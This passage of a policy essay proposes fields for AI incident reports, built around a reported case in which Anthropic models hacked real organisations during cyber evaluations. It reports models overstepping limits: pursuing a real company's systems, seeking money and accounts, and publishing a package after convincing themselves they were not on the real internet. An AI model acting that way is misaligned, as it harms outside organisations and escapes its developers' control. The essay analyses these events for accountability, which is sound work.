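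The account is fairly credible, because a company has little reason to invent break-ins by its own products. It is weaker evidence that nothing worse happened, because Anthropic did the review with Irregular, and both had made mistakes they might want to play down. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July hadn't noticed the intrusions themselves. Anthropic was discussing an outside review with METR, which would have access to all the transcripts.

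Some of the blanks may be deliberate, because details can help attackers. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Says Claude Mistook the Open Internet for a CTF* (2026) notes that neither the package nor the security company was named. Anthropic said it was withholding most transcripts to protect the affected organisations. Withholding details was clearly right for the organisation it hadn't yet reached, since publishing the name could have led criminals to an unrepaired flaw.

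The argument doesn't apply to every omitted detail. Criminals already know about weak passwords, and they would gain nothing from learning whether the rows held customer records. The package's name is harder to judge, because it might reveal something about the test or the security company, but owners of the other systems could use it to check their logs. Anthropic gave PyPI's staff the technical details, which helps those owners only if somebody passes them on. A company can put sensitive details in a confidential annex for regulators and state publicly what it has left out, why, and when it will reconsider.

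### Entry two: continuing risk to others

The harm entry covers what the models did before Anthropic stopped them, and the risk entry covers what could still go wrong. The public record lacks most of the numbers needed for the risk entry.

| Field | What the public record shows | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards left behind | Stolen credentials and unrepaired flaws. Anthropic was working with two organisations to fix the damage and was still trying to reach the third | Partly filled |
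| Hazards in later tests | Environments wrongly connected to the internet, and models that carry on when a target is real | Filled |
| Exposure | Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs, but didn't state how many had a live connection or how many it expected to run in future | Partly filled |
| Likelihood | Six harmful runs, with no rate for comparable conditions | Blank |
| Severity | No estimate of what a similar attack could do to a hospital, for example | Blank |
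| Safeguards | Anthropic stopped all cyber evaluations on 23 July, and planned closer monitoring and stricter checks on suppliers | Filled, mostly as plans |
| Residual risk | No estimate for tests after they resumed | Blank |

Dividing six by 141,006 gives a likelihood of about one in 23,500 runs, which badly understates the danger in the conditions that matter. In five of the six runs, the model went looking on the internet after it had trouble reaching its fictional target. If only 500 runs combined that difficulty with a live connection, the rate in those conditions would be one in 100. Nobody outside the companies knows how many such runs there were, so the expected-harm formula can't produce a useful estimate yet.

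Anthropic considers the incidents closer to "a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", meaning that the main fault was in the test set-up and the models were doing roughly what the exercise asked. There is a good case for this view. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation and hadn't limited where they could look, and the research model stopped on its own when the evidence changed.

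The four Opus 4.7 runs are evidence against it. The model carried on in all four, but in only two did it reason that the real company must be part of the exercise. Anthropic also concedes that the lengths Mythos 5 went to were less than ideal. Mythos 5 tried several ways to get money for a phone number, which it needed for an email account, before it found an email provider that didn't require one. It had noted early on that publishing the package would be wrong on the real internet, but then convinced itself that it wasn't on the real internet.

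This disagreement hardly affects the harm entry, because the security company lost its credentials either way. It matters much more for the risk entry, because disconnecting the machines would be enough only if the set-up was the whole problem. Mythos 5 also attacked real software in AISI's exercise that same month, where researchers had allowed internet access on purpose. The risk entry should therefore list the wrong connection and the model's behaviour as two hazards, each with its own safeguard.

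Anthropic adds that the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what these models did. If that is correct, it is reassuring for people who deal with the public models. The safeguards don't lower the risk from tests, because Anthropic switches them off to find out what a model can do.

### Entry three: risk to the developer

FAIR's six forms of loss work well as the fields for Anthropic's own losses.

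| Form of loss | What the public record shows | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Lost productivity | Anthropic stopped its cyber evaluations, at an unknown cost | Partly filled |
| Response costs | Staff reviewed 141,006 runs and contacted the victims, at an unknown cost | Partly filled |
| Replacement costs | Anthropic reported no damage to its own systems | Partly filled |
| Fines and judgments | Anthropic's account mentions none, and gives no estimate | Blank |
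| Reputation | Unfavourable news coverage and political attention, with no estimate of lost business | Partly filled |
| Competitive advantage | No estimate | Blank |

Some of this risk comes from events that Anthropic didn't cause. O'Neill and Ghaffary report in *Anthropic AI models hacked 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* that the series of accidental hacks, including OpenAI's, had led some politicians to call for federal guardrails or other oversight. New rules could cost Anthropic money and make later victims less likely. They would then raise one entry and lower another, which a single figure for "risk" would hide.

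The entry also needs a decision about materiality. *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reported expectations before the share sale that Anthropic might be worth as much as $2 trillion. If the breaches had cost it $20 million, that would be 0.001% of its value. Investors might still care, because customers pay Anthropic partly for being careful. A stolen set of credentials could matter far more to the security company. The report should therefore record a separate decision for each audience, with a reason and a date.

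Lawyers might object to publishing any of these entries. *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors its public statements about AI risks "may be used against us in litigation". The worry is reasonable, because Anthropic admitted in its July account that checking the internet connections beforehand could have prevented the breaches or made them less likely, and a victim's lawyer would quote that. A company that is punished for candour may write less next time, and other developers would learn less from its mistakes.

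American law on air crashes offers a partial model. Lawyers in a damages case can't use the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions about the cause of an accident, but they can use its investigators' factual reports. Legislators could similarly protect a developer's analysis of its own mistakes while letting lawyers use the facts about who was hurt. Protecting those facts too would go too far, because victims may need them to get compensation.

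Failing to disclose a breach also carries legal risk. *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents*, by the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, argues that OpenAI's and Anthropic's disclosures, nine days apart, don't establish an industry pattern but do show that the risk is "no longer hypothetical". A developer that kept telling investors such breaches were only a possibility would risk the kind of charge that the SEC has already settled with other companies.

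### Linking reports instead of merging them

Partnership on AI wants AI to become part of ordinary corporate reporting. It reviewed fifty large companies and found information on AI scattered across financial reports, sustainability reports and separate AI reports, some of it where a reader wouldn't look. Many sustainability reports, which are supposed to cover a company's effects on others, promoted the business value of AI. Only 10% of the companies described concerns raised by outsiders such as customers or civil society groups, and only 2% did so in a financial report.

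Partnership on AI proposes that experts first develop a way for a company to identify and rank all its AI-related impacts, risks and opportunities, and then use it to write recommendations on what to disclose. Companies, investors and other stakeholders would take part. This order makes sense because a company can't report on a harm it never looked for. But so far this is a plan for creating a standard, and a developer couldn't use it to write up the July breaches.

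Partnership on AI's *Companies are Using AI More Than Ever* leaves open whether the results in system cards should go into corporate reports or stay separate. It does call for better connections between documents, since harm to people can turn into a loss for the company. That is a good reason to link the entries but not to merge them, because a link lets a reader trace a harm to the resulting loss and also see when a harm caused the company no loss.

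Separate documents can contradict each other, though. In July, Anthropic reported break-ins by three models, while its October prospectus referred to four. The most likely explanation is that it found another case in between, but a reader who sees only the two numbers might suspect that one was false. Developers can avoid most of this confusion by keeping one dated factual record for each incident, with a reference number that every later document uses.

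With the facts in one place, the conclusions can safely differ. The same breach may be too small to matter to investors and still be serious for the security company. But if a developer told investors that no personal data was involved and told a regulator that several hundred customers were affected, the two accounts would contradict each other, and it would be better for readers to find the contradiction than for it to be hidden in one combined document.

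### A public risk statement

Bhaskar Chakravorti, a dean at Tufts University's Fletcher School, proposes that Anthropic file a "Public Risk Statement" alongside its prospectus, describing how its products could harm others. It would explain how people use the products, who might get hurt, who is responsible and how victims can seek compensation, according to UA.News' *Bhaskar Chakravorti urges Anthropic to file AI public risk statement*. It would also describe who checks the AI's work, and whether those people have the time, records and authority to overrule it.

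He bases the proposal partly on a duty Anthropic already has as a public benefit corporation. Delaware law requires such a corporation to report periodically on how it has served "those materially affected by the corporation's conduct". The security company would surely qualify, as would anyone whose private data was in those several hundred rows. "Materially" here refers to the effects of the conduct rather than to what a reasonable investor would want to know, so American company law already uses something like an impact test in at least one place.

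The duty is weaker than it sounds, because a company has to report only once every two years, and only to its stockholders. The board also chooses the objectives and the standards for judging success. In Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, experts similarly think Anthropic's governance gives the company wide leeway in measuring whether it benefits society.

Chakravorti complains that Anthropic's disclosures about public benefit describe effort rather than results. The company has pledged at least 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund, and Boston 25 News reports that its founders have committed to donate 80% of their wealth. These gifts could do a lot of good, but listing them doesn't tell readers whom the company's models have hurt. Under a generous reading of the Delaware law, Anthropic could comply without ever reporting that.

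To show what such a statement could add, Chakravorti compares the prospectus with a register of 103 AI risks that he compiled with Oxfam. The register lists who was harmed in each case and whether a remedy is ready. He found that Anthropic mentioned overreliance on AI once and did not mention the loss of workers' skills. Some of his other examples, such as a fraud algorithm in the Netherlands and a Kenyan worker who labelled toxic content, fit less well because they don't seem to have involved Anthropic's models. Readers would learn little about any one company from a statement that had to cover the harms of all AI, so each developer should report on its own products and suppliers.

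His emphasis on remedies is more useful. He estimates that laws that could have applied already existed in about four-fifths of the 103 cases. If that is right, many victims may have needed evidence, or a practical way to complain, more than a new law. The owner of one of the 14 other systems would be in that position, because they would have to learn that the package had run and then find out whom to contact before they could bring a claim.

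### A card that people can use

A full statement could still be too long or technical for most of the people it concerns. Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues (2025), in *Impact Assessment Card*, tested a short alternative. The card has three parts:

- the system's name, purpose and risk level under the EU AI Act
- its benefits, its risks with the measures against them, and some technical details
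- ways to report a problem, the company's registered office and any certifications.

The researchers began with three focus groups of four people each, made up of AI developers, compliance experts and members of the public. The groups produced 12 draft designs and eight requirements, which the researchers turned into one card. They then ran an online study with 235 people from the same three backgrounds, choosing the members of the public to reflect the US population by age, sex and race. Each participant read either the card or a full-length report, then wrote an email arguing for or against adopting the AI system it described. Among all three kinds of participant, those who read the card finished faster and wrote better emails.

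This is better evidence than most reporting proposals have, because the team tested whether readers could use the document. But the team was testing its own design, and the task was to argue about a system that nobody had deployed yet. A good email doesn't show that its writer could distinguish a hazard from an injury, or danger to the public from danger to the company. The study also can't show whether companies would fill in the card honestly. The card would best suit the entry on continuing risk, with a link to a longer record of any harm.

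Critics of forms worry that companies will fill them with boilerplate that could apply to anyone, and there is evidence to support them. thezvi describes filings like Anthropic's as "mostly repetitious boilerplate", and Partnership on AI found that companies often listed bias, privacy and accuracy as risks without stating how severe or likely they were. Bogucka and colleagues cite a study of model cards on Hugging Face, which found that developers tended to complete the training section and neglect the sections on environmental effects and evaluations.

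The report form should include questions that a company can't answer with a stock phrase like "We take security seriously". One such question is "On how many systems did the package run?" The company may write "unknown" if it explains what it did to find out, but it shouldn't be allowed to leave the field empty, because readers might take a blank to mean that there was no harm.

Small developers could reasonably object to the workload. A start-up with ten employees can't review 141,006 transcripts, though it would rarely have that many. The amount of work could depend on how many people a model might affect and how badly. A card would be the minimum, and a full harm entry would be needed only when something has gone wrong. Companies could also share some of the work, as NIST recommends for risk assessments generally. If a supplier like Irregular found a fault in its test environments, it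 could write one technical account for all its customers. Exempting small developers completely would be a mistake, because the security company would have lost the same credentials if a start-up's model had written the package.

### The fields a report needs

A developer could start with ten fields. Each would have supplied something that was missing, late or easy to misread in the July case.

| Field | Entry | What went wrong in the July case |
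|---|---|---|
| Everyone affected, including people not yet identified | Harm | The count of three organisations leaves out the owners of the other 14 systems |
| What each of them lost | Harm | Readers can't tell whether the several hundred rows described people or products |
| Dates of the event, its discovery and the warning to victims | Harm | The earliest break-ins were in April, but Anthropic found them on 24 July and told the victims on 27 July |
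| Who checked the account, and what they could see | Harm | It relied at first on two companies that had both made mistakes |
| Contact and route to a remedy | Harm | An owner who didn't know about the package had no obvious way to find out or make a claim |
| Number of runs or people exposed under comparable conditions | Risk to others | Dividing by all 141,006 runs makes the behaviour look rarer than it may be |
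| Each remaining hazard, with its safeguard and the latest test of that safeguard | Risk to others | Anthropic relied on a lack of internet access that neither company had properly checked |
| The company's own losses, listed by type | Risk to the developer | Nobody outside can tell what the breaches cost Anthropic, or whether it paid the victims anything |
| Materiality decision for each audience, with a reason and a date | All three | A cost too small to matter to Anthropic's investors could be serious for the security company |
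| What the company has withheld, why, and when it will reconsider | All three | Anthropic had good reason to hide an unrepaired flaw, but gave no date for naming the package |
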